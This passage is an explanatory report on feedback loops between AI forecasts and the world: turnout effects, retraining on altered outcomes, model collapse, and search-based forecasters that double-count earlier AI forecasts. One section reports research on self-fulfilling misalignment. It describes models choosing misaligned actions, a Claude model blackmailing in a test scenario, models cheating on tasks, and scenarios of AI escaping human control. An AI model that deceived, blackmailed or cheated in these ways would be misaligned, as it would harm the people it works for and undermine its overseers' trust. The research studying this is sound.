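| 30 Adams supporters and 20 Baker supporters stay at home | −10 |
| 10 Clark supporters vote for Baker to stop Adams | −10 |
| All 90 people together | 0 |

Adams leads by 70 votes with or without the poll, but turnout is five percentage points lower with it. An estimator who looked only at her lead would wrongly conclude that the poll had no influence. The four reactions could also balance differently at the next election, because they have different causes. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute bandwagon voting to mental shortcuts and underdog voting to a concern for fairness. In Besco's (2016) American survey experiment, party supporters were less likely to back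 a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked to others about how they would vote.

Staying at home has the most developed theory. In a 1968 model by William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, a person votes if

```
P × B + D  >  C
```

where P is the chance, as the voter sees it, of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty and C is the cost of voting. Suppose voting costs someone $12 worth of time, duty is worth $8 to her and winning is worth $500. She votes only if she thinks her vote has more than a 0.8% chance of deciding the election. The real chance in a national election is far smaller, so a forecast can change her decision only if she overestimates P to begin with. Someone who values duty at $15 votes whatever the forecast.

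### Win probabilities and vote shares

A forecaster can publish the share of the vote a candidate is likely to get or her chance of winning. The two numbers can look very different. If polling errors follow a bell curve and there are only two candidates, the chances are:

| Expected vote share | Chance of winning, margin of error ±3 points | Chance of winning, margin of error ±6 points |
|---|---|---|
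| 51% | 74% | 63% |
| 52% | 90% | 74% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A forecaster who underestimates the margin of error will make a close race look settled. The error is easy to underestimate because, as research on past polls has found, total error is often about twice the reported sampling error. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

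In the first study of *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of an American survey panel a forecast of a hypothetical race, either as a win probability or as the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. Those who saw a win probability were much more certain that the leading candidate would win. About one in ten mistook the probability for a vote share, reading an 85% chance of winning as 85% of the vote.

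In the second study, participants played a game that simulated elections. They voted less as the win probability moved away from 50%, while vote shares had no detectable effect. The format of a forecast may therefore matter as much as the information in it, and a chatbot that gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning could influence turnout more than one that predicts 52% of the vote.

Westwood and colleagues studied real elections using surveys from 1952 to 2016. People who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The link remained after they controlled for past turnout, party and the actual margin. But turnout in these surveys is self-reported, and people who care less about an election may be quicker to assume it is settled.

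To see how such a number could affect a result, take it as 2.5 percentage points and assume it is causal. If forecasts convince an extra 10% of a candidate's two million supporters in one state that the race is over, she loses 5,000 votes. If they also convince an extra 5% of her rival's two million supporters, he loses 2,500 votes, and her net loss is 2,500. The effect on the result therefore depends on whose supporters see the forecast. In 2016, every site with win probabilities that Westwood and colleagues examined had a left-leaning audience, and over 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. This is consistent with the forecasts having reduced her vote, but ordinary polls could also have made those Democrats confident.

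### Voters who already knew the result

France provides better evidence that information can reduce turnout. Before 2005, voters in its western overseas territories could still vote after television channels had announced the mainland result, based on exit polls and early counts. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares turnout before and after the reform, using other places to account for national trends. For example, if turnout rose from 50% to 63% in the affected territories and from 78% to 80% elsewhere, the reform's estimated effect would be 11 percentage points.

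In the real data as well, knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by roughly eleven percentage points, and those who voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. The comparison is unusually clean because the same territories voted under both systems and presidential elections had nothing else on the ballot. However, the reform also moved voting from Sunday to Saturday, which could have affected turnout by itself.

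Eleven points is probably too high for a forecast published before an election. The overseas voters had near-certain news of how most of the country had voted, and they got it on the day they had to decide whether to vote. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* finds a smaller effect, a fall in turnout of 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls while people in France were still voting. French media can't legally publish such polls before voting ends, so fewer people were likely to have seen them.

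The evidence from the United States is weaker. Television networks sometimes announce a winner while western states are still voting. Morton and colleagues describe studies that found barely any effect in 1964 and mixed effects in 1980, when Jimmy Carter conceded before western polls had closed.

### Why experiments disagree about close races

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, tested whether people are more likely to vote when they hear that a race is close. Their field experiments included one during the 2010 elections for US governors. Participants said how close they expected the race to be, then saw a poll that showed either a close race or a clear lead. They revised their expectations, but this had little effect on whether they voted.

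Other field experiments suggest that the effect of news about a close race depends on how people get it. Westwood and colleagues report that telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people the callers reached, while postcards had no effect. Researchers can't tell whether anyone read the postcards.

Reach can't explain the 2010 result, because the participants saw the polls and believed them. A better explanation is that most people vote out of duty or habit, so a change in P rarely affects their decision. A laboratory game removes much of that duty and makes each vote more likely to decide the result. One experiment that Morton and colleagues review had only three voters. If two of them each toss a coin to choose a candidate, the third breaks a tie half the time. Among ten million coin-tossing voters, the chance is about 1 in 4,000, and it is practically zero if one candidate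 has a clear lead. Such a game therefore probably overstates how many real voters a forecast would keep at home.

Estimates from field experiments can be too low for another reason. The experiments tell some voters that the race is close but don't change what the campaigns do. A published forecast of a close race may also lead campaigns to move money and volunteers into it, which raises turnout even among people who never saw the forecast. On the other hand, if a forecast of an easy win keeps many people at home, the win becomes less certain and anyone who notices has more reason to vote, which would shrink the forecast's effect on turnout.

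Polls don't always make the leader's supporters complacent. *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout* reports that in laboratory elections and in American governors' races from 1990 to 2005, the party ahead in the polls won by more than the polls had predicted, but only when the electorate was closely divided. Polls consistently biased against the leader could explain this pattern in the governors' races, but not in the laboratory elections.

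### Market odds and chatbot answers

Forecasts also reach the public through betting markets. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the US House of Representatives. The odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts influence markets. Traders could have misread the same early counts on their own, though it is hard to rule out the site's error as a cause.

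The influence can also start with a trader. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. Her price on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. Anyone who had bet against her before publication could have made a profit. According to a FiveThirtyEight investigation, the poll was probably fake and its creator may have belonged to a chat group of PredictIt users. Kid Rock, who hadn't declared himself a candidate, shared the poll and said he would take a "hard look" at running.

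*Price as Focal Point* proposes an index for judging which price moves the public will react to. The index multiplies three measures of trading, so a move scores highly if it lasts, traders mostly agree on its direction and many of them take part. On the betting site Polymarket, Donald Trump's price rose by about 11 cents after his June 2024 debate with Joe Biden, and by about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July. Four hours later, only two cents of the rise after the debate remained, while the rise after the assassination attempt had held in full. The index is 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

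These scores are rough because the paper had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was and only a qualitative estimate of how much traders agreed. Someone manipulating a thin market could also raise the score through one-sided buying. More importantly, a high score is a prediction that people will react, and the index contains no data on whether they did. A well-known market is also not necessarily reliable. A comparison of the 2024 markets found that the most visible one was the least accurate.

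According to the paper, donors, party officials and journalists probably react to odds far more than voters do. A single official can matter more than thousands of voters. Shortly before the 2016 election, James Comey, then head of the FBI, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had influenced his decision, as *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts. In a case like this, a forecast could have a large effect per answer.

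None of these studies tested what happens when voters ask a chatbot who will win. Their results suggest that the chatbot's answer could affect turnout more than the choice of candidate. A private answer gives people less reason to join the winning side than a front-page poll does, but a voter who thinks the result is already settled can stay home without knowing what anyone else has read.

An operator could measure the direct effect on turnout by showing a random half of its users a win probability and the other half a vote share. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom. If users agreed to have their names matched to these records, the operator could compare turnout in the two groups. With 500,000 users in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points, or 1,500 votes, which is more than the winning margin in some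 statewide elections.

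## Forecasts that enter the training data of later models

A forecast can still have effects after the election or the petrol shortage is over, because the web page containing it may enter the training data of a later model. That model can learn from the old forecast to give similar numbers. It can also learn from outcomes that the old forecast helped to cause.

### Copied forecasts and altered outcomes

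Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If most of the forecasts of petrol shortages in that text come from an earlier model that put the chance at 60%, the successor will tend to write 60% too. That is harmless if the earlier model was right, but if the true chance was 30%, the successor will tend to repeat the error.

Training a successor on questions that have since resolved can correct a mistake it copied from the earlier model. Suppose a developer trains the successor on 200 past weeks for which the earlier model gave a 60% chance that the stations would run dry. No drivers saw those forecasts, and the stations ran dry in 60 of the weeks. Forecasting 60% for every week gives a mean squared error of 0.30, while forecasting 30% gives 0.21, so the training moves the successor towards 30%.

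Now suppose all 100,000 drivers saw the forecasts and reacted as in the earlier example, so the stations ran dry in all 200 weeks. The same training moves the successor's forecasts towards 100%. They will be very accurate as long as drivers keep getting high forecasts, but training on the resolved questions will have reinforced the original mistake.

If a forecast is self-negating, the altered outcomes can instead hide a real danger. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, a successor trained on the results may learn that such pupils usually graduate. It will then rate them as low-risk, and the schools may stop helping them. The developer can reduce this problem by recording who got help and including that in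 the training data. For a public forecast, the developer can record which number people saw and how many saw it. As with the late tankers, this record is useful only if the number sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to the danger.

With long-range questions, outcomes can't correct either problem for years. Alexander got forecasts of 7% and 8.8% that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and both are already on the open web. If developers release a new model every six months, nearly 30 generations could train on them before the question resolves. As with the AI treaty, the 7% forecast could also look right because it drove funders away. Shorter-range questions help a little in the meantime. This year's drug trials can show whether a successor has inherited a general habit, such as underrating medical progress, but they are less useful for correcting a single mistaken forecast about 2040.

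Anthropic has documented a model copying published AI text, though the text was not forecasts. An early version of its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in one of the company's experiments, such as the name of an invented chicken company. Anthropic attributes this to about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment that it had released publicly and that ended up in the training data. The transcripts lacked the instructions that set up the fiction, and the model learned to make up the missing parts. Anthropic thinks the number of transcripts and their distinctive format contributed. It judged wider effects on the model's behaviour very unlikely, and further training mostly fixed the problem. A forecast can lose its context in the same way, for example if a page quotes "60%" but omits that the figure applied only if a tanker was late.

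### Retraining on the last model's effects

The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues analyses what happens when a developer keeps retraining on outcomes that the last model influenced. If D(θ) is the data that the world produces while model θ is in use, then

```
next model  =  the model with the lowest average error on D(current model)
```

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

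```
ε  <  γ / β
```

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how quickly the gradient of the error changes when the data or the model change. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the absolute value of the response slope. The condition then holds when the slope is between −1 and 1, as for the app that shows yesterday's crossing time.

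Convergence can still be slow. If the first forecast is 20 points from the stable one and the slope is 0.5, five retrainings bring it within one point. With a slope of 0.9, it takes 29 retrainings, which is more than 14 years if the model is retrained every six months. The petrol supply would probably have changed long before then.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, an event happens if the forecast is below 50% and doesn't happen otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0%, and each is completely wrong. A developer who stopped retraining and always published 50% would cut the squared error from 1 to 0.25.

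The 2020 proof doesn't apply directly to large neural networks, because their error doesn't always curve upwards as a function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) puts a similar condition on the model's predictions instead. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic theory also assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. This is a more serious gap for forecasting. Drivers who have lived through three false alarms, for example, will probably react less to the fourth.

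Data from places where nobody saw the forecasts make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, the limit on ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β). If half of the data come from regions without the fuel model, retraining converges for any slope between −2 and 2. However, large outside changes can move the stable point far between rounds.

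Like the crossing-time app, a predictor can also reach a self-consistent forecast without retraining. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 forum post, points out that this can happen if operators keep asking the predictor the same question and it can see its last answer, even if it has no special knowledge of itself.

### A stable model need not be the best one

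Suppose that in a week with a late tanker, the chance of a shortage is 60% if the published forecast is 50%, and it rises by 0.3 points for every point the forecast is above that. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is one that Perdomo and colleagues use.) Repeated retraining settles at a forecast of 64.3%, which equals the chance of a shortage when that forecast is published. But a forecast of 75% has a lower mean squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230. The shortage then happens 67.5% of the time, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high, but publishing it makes the outcome easier to predict. Retraining misses this forecast because each round fits the model to the last round's data without accounting for how the new forecast will change the outcome.

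The forecast with the lowest error isn't necessarily good for the drivers either. They would have the fewest shortages, 45%, if the model published a forecast of 0%, which would be badly wrong.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest error of any available model. Suppose a forecast of 50% would come true half the time and the response slope is 0.8, so raising the forecast by 10 points raises the event's probability by 8. Retraining then converges on 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25, although a forecast of 100% would have an error of only 0.10. Retraining alone won't move the forecast to 100%, but choosing between models by their accuracy might.

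### How an inherited bias adds up

Copied forecasts follow similar arithmetic. Let b be the number of points by which a model's forecasts are too high on average, w the weight that old outputs carry in the next model's training, and u the new bias that each generation adds. If the human-written text has no bias of its own, then

```
b(next)         =  w × b + u
eventual total  =  u / (1 − w)
```

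The table shows an invented example in which each generation adds 2 points of new bias and the first model learns only from human text.

| Weight of old outputs | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | no limit |

Inheritance adds less than a point at a weight of 30%, but accounts for eight of the eventual ten points at 80%. An audit that compared each model only with its predecessor would miss this buildup, because even at 80% the ninth and tenth models differ by just 0.3 points.

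The weight w can be high even if AI systems wrote only a small part of the web, because w depends on the text about the question being forecast. Thousands of people write about a presidential election, but one forecasting model might supply nearly all the published forecasts for one region's petrol stations. Human text can also carry the earlier model's bias if its writers consulted that model.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) applies the straight-line response, y = a + sŷ, to altered outcomes, which lets an estimator measure the slope, s, from three successive models. Suppose they forecast 20%, 32% and 38% for the same kind of week. The forecast rises by 12 points and then by 6, so the slope is 6/12 = 0.5. The part that doesn't depend on the model, a, is 32 − 0.5 × 20 = 22 points. The forecasts will settle at 22/(1 − 0.5) = 44%, half of which comes from feedback.

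Hardt shows that the method no longer isolates the slope if the stable part or the slope changes between rounds. This would make it fragile in practice, because successive commercial models usually differ in much more than their data. The method also can't distinguish copied forecasts from altered outcomes, because both make the next forecast depend on the last one in the same way.

Hardt also proves that retraining can converge when the slope is above 1, if the developer penalises large predictions. Suppose the slope is 1.5, the stable parts of two videos' predicted watch times are 10 and 5 minutes, and the penalty halves every new prediction. The predictions settle at 20 and 10 minutes. Their proportion is right, which is enough for ranking videos. But the penalty has distorted their size, and a probability must also be the right size.

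Taori and Hashimoto had studied biases that spread through copied outputs a few years earlier. In their setting, each round adds m new examples that people have labelled and k that the current model has labelled. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove that the total bias never exceeds

```
δ × (m + k) / m
```

where δ is the most by which a model's bias can exceed that of its training data. If δ is 2 points, the limit is 2.9 points when the model labels 30% of the new examples and 10 points when it labels 80%, the same as in the table.

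A model with a small δ is "consistently calibrated", meaning its outputs reproduce the proportions in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label will call them all nurses, and its successor will train on a much more lopsided set. Picking "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would preserve the original ratio. Similarly, if a forecaster writes "the stations will run dry" whenever it puts the chance above 50%, its successor may learn to treat a 60% chance as a near-certainty, a problem the forecaster can avoid by publishing the probability.

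The experiments in *Data Feedback Loops* covered image labels and generated text, so they are only an analogy for forecasts. One image task stayed stable, while in another the model increasingly exaggerated gender differences. Generated text became more toxic and repetitive, but less so when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most probable text. The theory also assumes that the model doesn't change which photographs people take, so it doesn't cover forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

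### The dispute over model collapse

Many researchers worry that AI text in training data could do more drastic harm. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models develop irreversible defects if developers train them indiscriminately on other models' output. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the effect as the loss of rare events from the models' output and a narrowing of their behaviour. Random sampling alone can remove rare events. If one document in 1,000 mentions some rare event, a random set of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of never mentioning it. A successor trained only on that set may never mention the event, and if it doesn't, neither will later models that learn only from its output. This would matter for forecasting, because rare events such as wars and bank runs are often the ones people most want forecast.

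The main reply is that developers don't throw away human text. Hardt cites 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues as evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can keep the loop stable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the effect of real data on a small artificial dataset, using the kind of model behind many image generators. The output stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was real, but gradually diverged when only 10% was.

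Other papers give more cause for concern about model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) presents collapse as inevitable without any real data and possible even with a small share of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to halt a model's progress.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error much larger than the model would have had with the same amount of natural data. Other researchers define it as a decline that continues with every generation until the model is useless. A forecaster whose bias settles at 10 points instead of 2 has collapsed under the first definition but not the second. The first definition is more useful for estimating influence, because a model can inherit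 a large bias and still work well enough to attract millions of users.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) has a good design for that comparison. It trains one line of models on their own output and a second line, from the same starting point, on the same amount of fresh human text. Comparing the latest model only with its ancestor would mix the effect of the synthetic text with that of any further training. A developer could adapt the design by training two successors, removing old AI forecasts from one's training data, and asking both the same unresolved questions. Any consistent difference between their answers would show how much the other successor had copied from the old forecasts.

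Copying also depends on which outputs people keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which a model's outputs change users' preferences, and those preferences determine which outputs go into the next round of training. If people mostly repost forecasts that came true, a successor's training data will overrepresent the earlier model's accurate forecasts, and the successor may rely too heavily on that model's style of forecasting.

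### Text that predicts how AI will behave

Forecasts about AI are a special case because a later model trained on a forecast can also be its subject. A language model learns from its training text how different characters behave, including AI assistants. If that text often describes AI systems deceiving their developers, the model may be more likely to act that way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developers intended.

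In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four small language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One trained on ordinary web text, and another trained on the same text after a filter had removed most mentions of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The scenarios came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in only one of them.

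| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model gives the best evidence that existing writing about AI has an influence, because its misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 percentage points. The extra documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect, which didn't carry over to other situations and disappeared after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. The model trained on those documents then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the positive documents lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the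 model trained on them then chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. In a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers add that further harmless training moved the models back towards their earlier rates.

Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, so a difference as small as 45% versus 51% may be partly due to chance. Their synthetic documents included news articles, stories and film plots about what an AI chose to do, whereas a forecast gives the probability that AI will do something. Published forecasts could therefore have less influence on a successor's behaviour than these documents did.

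Some of the test questions drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about AI systems that escape human control. Critics had accused the group of helping to cause what it predicted. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that one more story adds very little to the training data, and that post-training shapes a model far more than the documents it is trained on. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a cheat made Claude cheat more on difficult tasks, but ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect.

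The drop-in-the-ocean argument is sound for a single scenario, but we can infer little from it about the combined influence of all writing on AI, just as we can infer little about a shortage from one driver's answer. The experiment with the filtered model came closer to testing that combined influence. The argument about post-training has more support. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, using 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents of each kind and then training the model to reason about mathematics and code. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the models still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, though by less. In more realistic conversations there was no consistent difference, and when the models carried out tasks on their own, their average scores were about the same.

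Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on documents about Claude's "constitution", which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories of AI systems behaving admirably. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents also survived later training.

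OpenAI and Anthropic may have gotten different results because their documents had different contents. OpenAI's documents described an AI picking one of two actions, while Anthropic's explained at length what kind of character Claude is and what it values. The models and tests also differed, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, a forecast that gives only the probability that AI will misbehave should affect a successor less than one that explains in detail an AI's reasons for misbehaving.

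## Forecasters that find earlier AI forecasts in their searches

A forecaster with a search tool can find an earlier AI forecast within hours, while a successor model can't learn from that forecast until its developer trains it, which may take months. The forecaster searches for fresh information whenever someone asks it a question, and some of the pages it finds may contain an earlier AI answer to that question.

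### How a search-based forecaster works

A forecaster asked whether the petrol stations will run out of fuel this week might split the question into smaller ones, such as how much fuel the stations hold, whether the next tanker is on time and how drivers are behaving. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a language model writes search queries, a news search returns articles, another step ranks them by relevance, and the model answers from the most relevant ones. Newer systems read some results before deciding what to search for next.

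*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an elaborate version from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of the model research the question separately. A supervising model looks for points where they disagree and searches again to settle them. A formula then moves the answer further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On 64 questions that were still open when the system answered, its mean squared error was 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the search tool.

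### Where an earlier forecast gets in

If a model publishes a 60% forecast of a shortage on Monday morning, a second forecaster may find it that afternoon. It may also find a news story about the forecast, or another AI's summary of that story. A system asked Alexander's question about colds today can already find both AI forecasts and the human one in his Astral Codex Ten post.

Earlier AI forecasts can also reach a forecaster less visibly, through market prices. A forecaster may treat the price of a bet on a shortage as the opinion of a crowd, although AI traders helped set it. A central bank has the same problem when it reads bond prices that reflect its own guidance. Alexander points out that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets every week, and Preseen's founder told him that people with similar AIs now compete for the same bets. There seems to be no published estimate of AI systems' share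 of the trading.

### Counting one report three times

The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance of a shortage is odds of 1 to 9. If a port's report of a late tanker is three times as likely in weeks that end in a shortage as in other weeks, the report triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance.

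Suppose the forecaster also finds two AI-written summaries of the report and counts each as separate evidence. It triples the odds twice more, reaching 27 to 9, and answers 75%.

| Times the forecaster counts the report | Odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

When a forecaster reads a second source, it should multiply its odds of a shortage by how many times more likely that source is if a shortage follows than if it doesn't, given what the first source said. A summary of the port's report would be the same in either case, so the multiplier is 1. If the forecaster counts the summary as new evidence, a correction such as the AIA Forecaster's makes the mistake worse, because it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 75% into 87%.

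The same mistake can build up across forecasters. The first reads the report and publishes 25%. The second reads the report and the first forecast, triples the odds once for each, and publishes 50%. The third reads the report and both forecasts. Since a 50% forecast implies nine times the original odds, the third multiplies those odds by 3, 3 and 9 and publishes 90%. The forecast has risen from 25% to 90%, perhaps in a couple of days, with no news except the late tanker.

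Real models don't multiply this exactly, and some may average what they find. Averaging stops forecasts from growing more extreme with each round, but it carries old mistakes forward. If the first forecaster wrongly publishes 60% and the second's own research points to 20%, the second publishes 40%. A third whose research also points to 20% averages 60%, 40% and 20% and publishes 40% too. Readers then see two forecasters agreeing on 40%, although each one's own research pointed to 20%.

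### Why two similar answers are weak support

FutureSearch and Preseen gave 7% and 8.8% for the colds question. If each system typically misses the right probability by five points and their errors are independent, their answers will typically be about seven points apart. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap is only about two points. We would therefore expect a gap of 1.8 points from two systems that read the same pages and share most of their mistakes. We would also expect it from two very accurate systems, and we can't tell from the gap alone which we have.

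Alexander compared the systems' answers but not their sources. FutureSearch's 212 citations could include many accounts of the same few trials. Even if the systems used different sources, their answers wouldn't be independent, because the models in Spiro's study made similar errors without a search tool. The human forecaster's estimate of 5–10% adds more evidence, provided she hadn't consulted an AI.

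### How much AI text forecasters are likely to find

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which other important sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central. A forecaster is therefore more likely to find AI text when researching a question that only small local sites cover.

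The pages that search tools cite are better evidence, because the tools don't pick pages at random. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. About 16% of the cited pages whose text they could retrieve appeared to be AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, got much higher figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

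Different questions and definitions probably explain much of the gap. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for the best products, places or people, and marketers mass-produce pages that answer such questions. Druck and Smith also counted text of mixed origin as AI-generated. The June figure for their more general questions was 27.5%. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out uncertain cases, and in a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, their detector classed 31% as human. The 16% figure is more relevant to forecasting questions about politics, though it is probably too low.

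Neither figure measures how often a forecaster finds an earlier AI forecast. A port may use AI to polish a report that contains real news, and a human journalist may write an article about an AI's forecast. A detector would flag the port's report and miss the article, even though only the article passes an AI forecast on to later forecasters.

Search software can also favour AI text. Many search systems use neural retrievers, which rank pages by meaning instead of matching keywords. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews evidence that these retrievers rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. One proposed reason is that they score predictable wording as more relevant. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to training data in which relevant documents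 tend to differ from irrelevant ones in fluency and word choice. Its two remedies both reduced the bias. Keyword search has no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, warn that AI pages may come to dominate search results and make the sources less diverse.

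### What audits of forecasting benchmarks miss

Researchers often test forecasters on questions that have already resolved, and limit the search to pages from before a cut-off date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that this limit often fails to keep out later information. Google returned at least one page with strong evidence from after the cut-off for 71% of questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. A page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One page was a missile database from 2017 that its owners had updated until 2023.

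Better filters let through far less. *OracleProto* (2026) reports facts about events after the cut-off in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. But its audit counts only such facts, not predictions, so an AI forecast from the day before the cut-off would not count as a leak. The filter also aims to remove speculation about later events, but the 1.37% doesn't show how well it does that. A clean leakage audit is therefore not evidence that a forecaster saw no other forecasts.

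### Tests that come close to the loop

The most direct evidence comes from showing models a market price. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same search tools and 265 questions from Polymarket. With the price hidden, their own trained model and four leading commercial models had mean squared errors of 0.254 to 0.286, slightly worse than always answering 50%. With the price available, all the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, while the price alone scored 0.189. They conclude that the models' forecasts converge on the crowd's. Copying is the simplest explanation, because no model reliably beat the price, though similar scores don't prove it. If AI traders had pushed the price in the wrong direction, these models would probably have repeated the error.

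Druck and Smith tested what happens when a model reads its own work. They had GPT-5.2 answer a question ten times using real web pages as sources. They then turned one answer into an article, added it to the pool of pages, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. The model had to search the pool, so the new articles competed with the originals. For questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are, all ten answers named the same items in 7% of cases at the start and 74% at the end. Agreement didn't rise like this when the researchers added no articles. In another version, the answers became identical for 23% of questions when the researchers replaced just one source, and for 29% when they replaced every source. Repeated runs of one question settled on different names, so the names the model settled on depended partly on which article happened to come first.

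The model also cited its own articles more often than their number or quality justified. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models generally prefer model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, using forecasters from several companies won't stop the feedback loop, because each would favour the others' text as much as its own.

However, questions about the best streamer have no correct answer, and nobody added new human-written articles during the simulations. Forecasting questions usually attract fresh news, and a report that the tanker has docked should outweigh any number of old forecasts. The simulations more closely match a question like the one about colds, on which little may happen for years.

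No study appears to have measured the whole process, in which one AI system's forecast is published, another system finds it in a search, and the second system changes its own forecast. An operator could measure this by choosing 200 obscure questions, publishing its forecasts for a random half, and asking other companies' forecasters all 200 a week later. If their answers were closer to the operator's on the published half than on the unpublished half, the difference would be the effect of publication.

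### Checking where a forecast came from

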